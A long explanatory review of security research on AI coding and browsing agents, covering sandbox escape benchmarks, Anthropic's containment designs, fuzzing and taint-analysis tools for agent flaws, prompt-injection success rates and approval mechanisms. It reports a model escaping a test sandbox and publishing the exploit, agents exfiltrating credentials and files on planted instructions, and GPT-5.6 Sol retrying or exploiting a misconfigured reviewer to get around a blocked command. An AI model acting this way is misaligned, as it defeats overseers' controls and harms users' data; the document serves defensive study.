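Marchand and colleagues contrast Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Claude Opus 4.5. The 56% is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18), since it succeeded in only 49% of individual attempts. The comparison also overstates the improvement between models, because Mythos Preview could use 40 times as many tokens and success rates generally rose with the token limit.

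GPT-5.2's low score may partly reflect unwillingness to do the tasks. It refused 4 of the 18 in its first response, used language resembling a refusal at some point in about 46% of attempts, and stopped early in 92.3% of its failures. The researchers suggest a different cause, that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent. A model might also refuse a planted instruction, but an operator can't assume that a refusal means the model is unable to escape.

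*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes two other benchmarks. RedCode tests whether agents will run or write code known to be risky. Agents were more likely to refuse risky operating-system actions than code with subtle bugs. SandboxEval checks whether a test environment leaks data or allows unwanted network access.

SandboxEscapeBench measures how well a model can escape from a weak container, not how likely it is to escape from a well-maintained one. Its tasks had no monitoring and excluded attacks on the hypervisor. They also used only publicly known flaws, so the results don't show how well models can find new ones.

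OpenAI concluded from its own testing that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a broad judgement about cyber ability and doesn't measure how often the model would escape a particular sandbox. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model ran its own code inside a common web browser, but the test had turned off the browser's content sandbox. Under ordinary settings, a complete attack would also have required escaping that sandbox.

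Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox after testers told it to try. The model developed what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, reached the internet, emailed the researcher in charge and published details of the escape online. One success doesn't give a rate, but it shows that the model could escape from a restricted environment outside the benchmark.

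### How Anthropic contains its own agents

In May 2026, Anthropic published *How we contain Claude across products*, a detailed account of its sandboxes that describes a different kind of isolation for each of three products. Willison (2026) welcomed it because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so this sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another.

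Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine because it needs the developer's files and tools. It sandboxes commands using restrictions built into the operating system. A sandboxed command can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and by default it can't use the network. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs with these restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval could lead that process to run a command unsandboxed.

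Cowork, an agent for general office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine with its own kernel. The machine can access a folder the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder, but no other files on the host. The user's credentials stay outside the machine, which instead gets a token with limited permissions for each session. Anthropic can cancel this token without affecting the user's login.

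An outside researcher found that a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder could make Claude send the user's other files to an attacker. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The network filter checked only the destination, and it allowed the upload because Cowork needs Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

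Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a downloaded project could run an attacker's code before the user answered. Three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 described flaws of this kind. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code read and run a project's settings only after the user agrees.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

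Anthropic reports that its hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters were dependable, while components it had built itself failed. The Semantic Kernel case was similar, since the failure was in a helper function rather than the sandbox. But Anthropic's account covers only the failures it knew about. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents gained control of the virtual machines around their containers, so the container layer can fail too.

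Anthropic has also moved the program that runs the agent out of Cowork's virtual machine and onto the host, so Claude can still help the user if the virtual machine fails to start. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. Local MCP servers now run on the host too, so a flaw in one of them, like the command flaw in aws-mcp-server, could affect the user's computer directly.

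Strong isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Companies' security software runs on the host and can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic's own test environments had less protection than these products. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that at the time of the Irregular incidents, cybersecurity tests relied largely on the environment being configured correctly. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added an automatic monitor that can block an escape attempt before the action runs, end the task and alert a person.

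For tests by outside partners, Anthropic now recommends that the sandbox connect only to the model's own interface by default, that access keys be stored outside the sandbox, and that the partner check this configuration before every test. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests run with its own sandbox tools, it found no case where a model had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used several misconfigurations, but none of these compromised systems outside the sandbox.

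## How are these paths found by testing?

Researchers find these paths mainly through static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and traces data from the model's output to a dangerous operation. Fuzzing runs the program with many generated inputs and records what happens. In 2026 a fuzzing tool called ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of 20 popular open-source applications, and 302 of them involved more than one tool. Testers can also work by hand, as IBM's did, but those 20 applications had 998 tools in total, far too many to combine by hand.

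### What a test has to establish

A complete test establishes that:

1. The code contains a path from text an attacker can influence to a sink.
2. The model can be brought to pass the attacker's content along that path.
3. Harm follows when it does.

Many sinks fail the first condition. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 calls to dangerous functions that their fuzzing tool, AgentFuzz, had classified as safe. In 78 of them, users could not influence what reached the function.

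A refusal is weak evidence about the second condition only. Suppose a tester asks the ticket shop's chatbot to open an internal address and the model declines. The lookup function will still fetch any address it receives, so a different wording, another attempt or a new model may get the request through.

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single attempt misses a real flaw. They ran the same test input five times for each of 100 flaws they had already confirmed. Only 91 of the 500 attempts (18.2%) triggered the flaw. If every attempt had an independent 18.2% chance of success, all five attempts at a flaw would fail 37% of the time (0.818⁵). The real share is probably higher, because some flaws are harder to trigger than others.

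A successful test can also mislead. Testers normally use a harmless instruction, such as printing a number, and a model that follows it may still refuse a destructive one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore retested their 34 confirmed flaws by hand with harmful commands. They could exploit all 34, but for 14 of them they first had to overcome the model's restrictions, and for 5 they had to escape restrictions on the code.

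### Tracing data through the code

A conventional scanner follows a value from one variable to the next by reading the code between them, but a call to a language model has no such code between its input and its reply. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that established scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep treat the model's reply as opaque and so miss any attack that passes through it. Treating every reply as attacker-controlled would instead raise many false alarms, since a model may reduce a customer's long message to a "yes" or "no".

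LLMSmith, an early tool from 2024, avoided this problem by following function calls instead of data. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, by Liu, Deng and colleagues, describes how they used it to look for chains of calls from a function meant for application developers to one that runs code. In LangChain, for example, a function that creates an agent for spreadsheet-style files calls one that creates an agent for data tables. That agent loads a tool that passes code to Python's `exec`.

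LLMSmith extracted 51 such chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, with a false alarm rate of 13.7%. The researchers found 20 flaws this way, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The researchers then tested 51 potentially affected applications and successfully attacked 17.

The same tool did much worse when Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 20 complete agents. It found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms, often because no user could influence the data reaching the dangerous function. It also missed 25 known flaws, 16 of them because its list of dangerous functions had only three entries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built a competing tool, but the difference is plausible. A framework function that runs code written by a model is risky wherever a developer might use it, while a finished application is vulnerable only if strangers' text reaches that function.

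TaintP2X, a 2026 tool, follows the data and treats the model's output as the source. He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, describe how it works:

1. It finds the places where a program calls a language model, using a list of 97 common functions. A separate model identifies functions that the program's developers wrote around these.
2. It traces the output through the program to any of 236 dangerous functions.
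3. A model discards paths that start from a fixed prompt, because no user can influence them.
4. A model also discards paths on which the program checks the output adequately.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws (77.1%), compared with 17 for LLMSmith and 7 for AgentFuzz. The LLMSmith and AgentFuzz figures are hard to interpret because neither tool could analyse many of the 35 cases.

He and colleagues then scanned 4,772 GitHub projects and reported 101 possible paths in 75 of them. They submitted 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 when the paper appeared. When they evaluated the complete tool, 36 of its 114 findings were false alarms. The discarding steps also seem to have removed some real paths, since the number of real findings fell by 17, from 95 to 78. He and colleagues count only 4 as wrongly discarded and don't explain the difference.

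Xu and colleagues' own method, PRISM, estimates how much of each part of the prompt survives in the output. It distinguishes five levels, from word-for-word copying to no trace. A command hidden in a review is unlikely to reach a database if the model turns the review into a star rating, but a command in a search phrase that the model copies might.

PRISM reached an F1 score of 81.7%, a measure that combines the share of real paths a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The best alternative scored 62.8%, and assuming that everything in the prompt passes through the model scored 47.5%. PRISM also flagged every vulnerable version and cleared every repaired one for six CVEs in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, but six cases are too few to establish a rate.

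### Trying many inputs

Static analysis can find a path in the code without showing that a model will take it, and it can also miss paths. Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied an agent whose search tool ran part of the search text as Python if the text contained a certain keyword. The agent started its tools through one general function, which ran whichever tool the model named, so the code had no direct link from the chat to the search tool for a scanner to follow.

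A fuzzer runs a program and observes what it does. Traditional fuzzers change random bytes in an input and check whether the program crashes or runs new code. Random changes to a chat message mostly produce nonsense, and running new code reveals little about an agent. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may run the same code whether it is reading a file or changing one, because the important difference is which tool the model chose.

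AgentFuzz picks a dangerous function and tries to make the agent call it:

1. It traces the function calls backward from the dangerous function and collects the names of the components along the way.
2. A language model infers from these names what the components do, and writes an ordinary request that should need them.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent and records which functions run.
4. It scores the requests tried so far, revises the most promising one and tries again. It stops when a harmless test value reaches the dangerous function or after five minutes.

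The score is *F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − *P*. *S* is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target. *x* is the number of steps in the code between the target and the nearest function that ran. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses a request or its chain of calls, so that it also tries others.

With these weights, the model's rating can add up to 5 points, while distance adds at most half a point. The results also suggest that distance contributes little, since AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with the full score, 27 without the model's rating, and 26 when it chose requests at random.

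The 34 flaws were in 14 of the 20 agents tested, among 828 calls to dangerous functions. Manual review found no false alarms, and the flaws had led to 23 CVEs by publication. Testing cost no more than $6.90 per agent in model fees.

AgentFuzz missed some flaws. One of the 83 calls it had classified as safe was vulnerable, but only across two exchanges. The agent stored the attacker's text during the first and used it during the second. At that rate, about 10 of all 794 calls that AgentFuzz classified as safe would be vulnerable, though an estimate from a single case is very rough. The reported recall of 97% doesn't include these possible misses, because it counts only the 35 flaws the researchers knew about.

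VeriGrey tests how an agent responds to planted instructions. It records the sequence of tools the agent uses and builds further tests from any input that produces a new sequence. Zhang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 agents on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for attacks on agents, and report a 33% gain over a method that couldn't observe the agent's internal steps.

The researchers also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. It flagged a simple planted instruction as suspicious and ignored it. VeriGrey found other inputs that led to several kinds of attack, which a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed.

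Fuzzing can also find flaws that let requests exhaust a server's resources without running an attacker's code. The tool in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* found 36 of these flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

Results from a benchmark may not carry over to a company's own product. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* that real applications were more vulnerable to prompt injection than those used in research. Simple attack instructions also worked better than complex ones, so a simple test can be useful.

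### Working backward through several tools

Testing one tool at a time can miss an attack in which every step looks reasonable. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Together, these steps can run a stranger's code on the agent's machine.

ChainFuzzer looks for such chains by starting at the end:

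1. It finds tools that pass their input to a dangerous function. The tool that runs files qualifies because its input determines what runs. A tool that always ran the same fixed command would not.
2. It looks for other tools that could supply this input. The run tool needs a file, which the save tool can create. The save tool needs content from the download tool, which in turn needs an address from the search tool.
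3. A language model discards chains that make no sense as a task, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index.
4. The model writes a request that asks the agent to use the remaining chain's tools in order.
5. ChainFuzzer sends the request and records a trace, which lists each tool call with its arguments, its result and any error.
6. If the agent departs from the chain, ChainFuzzer uses the trace to repair the request and tries again.

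In the patch example, the agent might download the patch without saving it, so the run tool would find no file. The trace would show where the chain broke, and ChainFuzzer would add an instruction to save the file first. ChainFuzzer changes only the part of the request that caused the problem, and it accepts the request once the agent has followed the chain in five consecutive runs.

ChainFuzzer then adds test content to the user's message or to something a tool reads, such as a downloaded file, and checks whether that content takes effect at the last tool. It also keeps testing after the model refuses, and without this step it confirmed only 132 flaws.

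Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source applications, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Tools examined | 998 |
| Tools whose input can reach a dangerous function | 199 |
| Possible chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a reliable request | 2,213 |
| Confirmed flaws | 365 |
| Confirmed flaws that need more than one tool | 302 |

The flaws affected 19 of the 20 applications. The most common kinds let an attacker run system commands (121 flaws), make the server send requests for them, known as SSRF (97), or run code (79). The test content came from the user's message in 225 cases and from outside material in 140. The whole test took 68 hours.

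Wu and colleagues ran the original and repaired requests for a sample of 200 chains, ten times each. The repairs raised the share of runs in which the agents followed the intended chain from 27.05% to 95.45%. Without the repairs, ChainFuzzer would have confirmed 96 flaws. The researchers also checked the 200 chains by hand and found that 183 were correct at every link.

The 95.45% comes from tests in which ChainFuzzer's requests tell the agent which steps to take. Someone who plants text on a web page doesn't control what the user asks for, so the figure is not the success rate of a real attack. The 140 flaws involving outside material show that an attack could work if a user made a suitable request, but the experiment doesn't measure how often users make such requests.

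Fixing the 365 flaws may also take fewer than 365 repairs, because they all end in one of 199 tools and one repair may close several flaws that share a tool. This may partly explain why AgentFuzz found only 34 flaws in its 20 agents, although both tests covered 13 of the same applications. The two testing tools also used different models and different standards of proof.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the model

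A model's own account is poor evidence of what happened on the server. A chatbot might answer a sum correctly and say it used the calculator when it didn't, or delete a record without mentioning it. LLMSmith's testing procedure included a "hallucination test" partly because a model's answers can be unpredictable, but evidence from the surrounding software is more reliable.

AgentFuzz attaches monitors to dangerous functions while the agent runs. If a harmless test value reaches one of these functions, the monitor records it regardless of the model's chat reply. A tester who can't modify the program can check the server's log instead, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did for requests that returned an empty response.

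Testers can also have the attack create a harmless marker file. He and colleagues used one to confirm a flaw in AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow program ComfyUI. AnyNode ran Python written by a model after checking it against a blocklist, but the list omitted some ways of writing files. The marker file on the server proved that code could get past the check and change the file system.

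The same team used a marker file to test gpt-engineer, a tool that lets a model edit a software project. The tool was supposed to write only inside the project's folder, but the marker file appeared outside it. This happened because the tool checked the start of the file's path before working out where the path led. A sound check works out the final location first, then confirms that it is inside the project's folder.

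ChainFuzzer uses a different kind of evidence for each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Evidence that ChainFuzzer requires |
| --- | --- |
| System command | The test content reaches the function that runs commands |
| Code | The test content reaches the function that runs code and has a visible effect |
| SSRF | The server sends a request to an internal address or a designated test address |
| Database query | The test content changes how the database responds |
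| Template | The result of a test expression appears in the finished page or text |

The standard for system commands is the weakest because it requires no visible effect. Command flaws are also the largest group, making up a third of the total. Many agents are supposed to run commands for their users, so reaching the function that runs them may be normal behaviour. Whether it is harmful depends on who sent the command and what the machine can access.

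A test that has no effect doesn't prove that the application is safe either. Wu and colleagues note that an SSRF test may fail because the test machine blocks outgoing requests or because the target requires a login. The flaw could still be exploitable on a production server with different settings, so testers should record the network rules and permissions along with the result.

### Testing the repair

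A flaw isn't closed until someone has tested the fix. Ma and colleagues built such tests for the flaws in LiLCVE and used them to evaluate five AI repair agents, each paired with each of four models. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked several variants of the attack and kept the software's normal functions working.

The security tests sent fixed examples of harmful output to the code that handles the model's text, rather than asking a model to produce the attack each time. That way, a bad repair couldn't pass just because the model had refused to write the attack.

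On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model. This rate was 10.8 percentage points lower than for other flaws in LLM software and 15.5 points lower than for conventional flaws. The paper's introduction gives 10.8 points as the difference from conventional flaws, but this appears to be a mistake, because the detailed results list an average of 36.6% for other flaws in LLM software.

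Among the failed repair attempts that produced a patch, 72.3% passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. In 219 cases the software still worked but at least one attack still succeeded, and in 120 cases the patch blocked the attacks but broke a normal function.

One repair agent tried to fix the LlamaIndex database flaw by rejecting queries that contained certain words. This blocked the attack but also rejected harmless queries in which one of those words was part of a name. The developers' fix works inside the database engine and doesn't depend on a query's wording.

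ChuanhuChatGPT's chat page displayed the model's web code without cleaning it. An agent added a cleaning step to the usual route for messages, but messages that the program had already formatted took another route and skipped it. The developers instead cleaned every message just before displaying it.

The developers' own patches were also longer for flaws that need a model, changing a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in LLM software. Ma and colleagues calculate that the odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for flaws that need a model. The gap shrank to 22% when they adjusted for severity, programming language and other differences together, but they give no confidence interval for that figure.

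The averages include older models. Three of the five combinations that used GPT-4o repaired three flaws each, the lowest result. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of 41.

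## Can the model's refusals or a person's approval stop the attack?

The newest models resist most planted instructions, and a person who must approve the model's actions can catch some of the ones it follows, but a persistent attacker may get past both. In an outside test that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 8.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Approval often fails because people can't see what they are approving, or have approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. Companies also disagree about who should fix the underlying flaw.

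### The case for relying on the model

Models resist simple attacks much better than they did in 2023. Techniques like the SQL attacks that always worked on GPT-3.5 failed on newer models in 2026. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do too well on them for the results to be informative, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model.

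Some models have resisted every attack in a particular test. Claude Opus 5 did so in 129 scenarios in which an agent used a web browser, The Decoder reports from Anthropic's system card. The older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Cheaper models, which a company might well choose for a public chatbot, are improving too. One example is Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*).

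The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that both Anthropic and OpenAI have used. The benchmark plants instructions in material that an agent reads while it writes code, uses tools or operates a computer. The instructions are meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as steal data or compromise a system. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, averaged over the scenarios.

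| Model | Success rate within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Anthropic published the Claude figures and OpenAI published the other two. The companies may have tested different attacks or used different safeguards, so the gap between Opus 5 and Astra is less certain than the improvement within each company's models. Google has published less. Its model card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat.

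There are also good reasons, apart from test scores, to rely on the model. An agent that repairs servers has to run powerful commands, and the same command may be a repair in one situation and sabotage in another. A model with the whole conversation as input can sometimes distinguish the two, which is hard to do with ordinary code. A model that resists attacks better also gives some protection to tools with undiscovered flaws.

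### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker usually needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is about 63%.

An attacker can easily make a hundred attempts. A program can send that many messages to a public chatbot in minutes if the application doesn't limit them. With indirect injection, an attacker can plant one text and get a hundred attempts when a hundred users' agents read it.

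Repeated attacks could still succeed against a model with a perfect test score. If the 129 browser scenarios were independent samples, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 2.3%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, however. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on. With eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 79%, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

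The same reasoning gives a range for Astra. If every Gray Swan scenario were equally vulnerable, an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would rise to about 45% within 100. If attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would stay at 8.5%. The true rate for an attacker who repeats the same kinds of attack should lie between the two. But these rates are averages across scenarios, and a real attacker can look for the weak ones.

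The risk implied by a published success rate also depends on what the rate counts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is the share of individual attempts that succeed, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, an attacker making that many attempts would fail in more than 99% of scenarios.

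### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing from a failure. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested leading models against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Fixed prompt templates worked in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the successful attacks used another model to rewrite the prompt after a refusal, usually succeeding within one or two rewrites. Further rewrites helped little, so the attacker gained much more from changing the prompt after a refusal than from continuing to try.

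Jailbreaks differ from planted instructions, but defences against both need similar testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that researchers should test a defence against attackers who know about it and adapt to it, because defences that stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against such attackers.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train its models and to test them internally. In the internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23%. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, while Gray Swan's test gave 8.5%. The two tests differ in other ways, but training that helps most against attackers similar to GPT-Red could produce such a gap. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, which is a better check. Gray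 Swan's 1,810 attacks are also a fixed collection, so attacks designed specifically for Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to draw out bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

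The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in the restricted coding environment but did badly through a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks through the chat but failed more often against those through tools and outside content. TicketOracle's results varied greatly between models and types of request, and LogJack's varied with the system prompt.

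A newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be true, because Mythos 5 did better than one earlier model but worse than another on coding and computer-use safety tests. A company that changes models should repeat its own tests.

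Resisting planted instructions is also different from refusing a harmful request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports prompt-injection results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every test it includes. But Anthropic also found the model more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Someone who types an attack into the ticket shop's chatbot makes the request directly, so resistance to planted instructions would not necessarily protect the shop.

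### A second model as a guard

An injection detector is a separate program, often another model, that checks text before the main model reads it. Developers can add one without changing the main model. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, added safeguards reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The two commercial detectors in Shah's tests on cloud logs caught at most one of 32 attacks.

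Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay quoted by Willison (2025), argue that using separate models doubles the attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in. This seems too strong for a detector that can only block text, because an attacker who fools it gets no further than if it weren't there. The argument is stronger if the detector has its own tools, or if a company removes other protections because it has a detector.

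False alarms are a more practical difficulty. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. A detector that caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million pages, more than 1,000 for every real injection. An operator would probably make the detector less sensitive, which would let more attacks through. Anthropic faces a similar trade-off with its safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. For Opus 5.5 it temporarily chose a wider safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms.

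A second model can also review the agent's actions, regardless of what text led to them. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the Auto-review feature uses another model to approve or block certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If a command is blocked, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything similar.

OpenAI tested how agents respond to such a rejection. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands. In 0.3% of cases it exploited a gap in a badly configured reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the decision. The test measured the agent's own behaviour, without an outside attacker. But if a reviewer judges each new version of a command separately, a misled agent gets repeated chances to have one approved.

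### What a person can approve

Many agents ask a person to approve risky steps. This doesn't help if the person is the attacker. A stranger who tells the ticket shop's chatbot to open an internal address will also approve the request. Someone at the shop could approve requests instead, but a public chatbot may handle thousands of conversations a day, which may be too many for staff to keep up with.

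Approval is more useful against indirect injection, where the user is honest. The main problem there is approval fatigue, in which users tend to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a user who approves everything makes the right choice 999 times and may never find out about the mistake. Reading every request takes time, and the user rarely sees the benefit.

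Users can often turn off the approval requests. The coding agent Continue, for example, lost most of its protection in the mode that skips them.

An agent can instead ask for approval only before important actions. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that tells the model when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. In simulated workplace tasks, this policy reduced the share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of disclosing data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

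The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the results mostly show how well the policy prevents mistakes. They are weaker evidence about attacks because the model decides when the policy applies, and a model that has accepted a planted instruction as legitimate may not ask.

A person can also approve something they can't see, such as the hidden instructions in IBM's test of the GitHub assistant. Eykholt and colleagues explain that developers had a second chance to review the assistant's work, when it proposed a code change for them to accept. That review protected the project's code but not the assistant's server, because the assistant had already run its commands by the time the developer saw the proposal.

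An agent with enough access might remove the approval step. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, typically runs with all the permissions of the user's account, and its main session has no sandbox by default. Eykholt and colleagues warn that planted text could in theory make OpenClaw change its own settings or code and turn off its security features, but they don't report carrying out this attack.

### Confirming inside and outside the chat

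When an agent asks for confirmation inside the chat, the model writes the question, so an attacker who has manipulated the model may be able to influence how it describes the action. The user's answer also goes back to the model as text, in the same sequence as the rest of its input, so a planted message might cause the model to proceed as if the user had already agreed.

A separate channel takes both jobs away from the model:

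1. The model outputs a tool call, and the application holds it without running it.
2. The application's own code displays the function and its exact arguments in a window or phone app that the model can't write to.
3. The logged-in user approves or rejects the call there.
4. If the user approves, the application runs that call and no other. Any change to the arguments requires a new approval.

The application also has to verify that the approval came from the user. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether a person had clicked. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how researchers at Manifold Security used another browser extension to forge the click. The assistant could then read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users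 who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the assistant read them silently.

This attack didn't require the model to treat a planted instruction as genuine. A confirmation outside the chat protects the user only if other programs can't produce it.

A user can approve a request without understanding it. In Snyk's attack on the Amazon tool server, the extra command was visible but easy to miss. The application could reduce this risk by showing each command separately and describing its effect in plain words, provided ordinary code writes the description.

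### Who has to fix the flaw

Microsoft blames the tools and its own framework for the two Semantic Kernel flaws. It says the model was "behaving exactly as designed" when it turned language into tool calls, and that the mistake was trusting the result. One reason to hold the framework responsible is that many applications share it, so a flaw in it affects them all. Customers could also fix these flaws by upgrading, without rewriting their agents.

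This explanation fits the hotel search well, because a city name should never have run as code. It fits less well when a tool is meant to run commands, because the framework may be working as its developers intended. In that case, the failure is in the model's choice of command or in the agent's permissions.

The team behind the GitHub assistant held users responsible, arguing that anyone who tags an issue consents to everything the agent does. This is partly reasonable, since the owner installed the assistant and chose which issues to give it. But the owner could consent only for their own project, and the assistant could also reach copies of projects belonging to other customers, who had not tagged the malicious issue.

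Other vendors leave safety to the developers who build on their products. The vendor of the chatbot platform that IBM tested expected customers to add safeguards before production, and Amazon doesn't consider the AgentCorruption attack a vulnerability in its platform. A vendor can reasonably argue that it doesn't know which files or outside addresses a customer's agent needs, and that strict defaults would break legitimate uses.

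Eykholt and colleagues think this puts too much of a burden on developers and users. Cloud companies publish agreements that divide security tasks between the provider and the customer. But they argue that AI developers often leave security to the model, with only vague prompts to guide it, or to users who can't fully assess the risks.

More settings don't necessarily help. OpenClaw has allowlists at several levels and complicated rules for which one takes priority. A user can write a valid policy that permits more than they intended, and an automatic audit may miss the mistake because it can't compare the policy with the user's intent. Eykholt and colleagues would rather have researchers provide ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple function call.

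The companies that train models have accepted part of the work, but OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers of the surrounding software therefore can't leave the problem to those companies. Customers can best decide which outside addresses their own agents need, but only the vendor can isolate the servers they share.

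## Which controls outside the model close the path?

Developers can close most of these paths with ordinary code that limits which tools exist, what values the tools accept, whose permissions they use and where the server can connect. These limits hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. In the ticket shop, a lookup function that accepts an event number instead of a web address would block the requests behind all five TicketOracle attacks. An agent that has to read strangers' text and act on private data needs a more elaborate design. One such design, CaMeL, lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points in a recent test.

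### Assume the attacker writes the tool calls

If any value the model can influence counts as attacker-controlled, developers can test a design by assuming that the attacker writes the tool calls directly and working out what the surrounding software would let them do. David C similarly describes the worst case of a prompt injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

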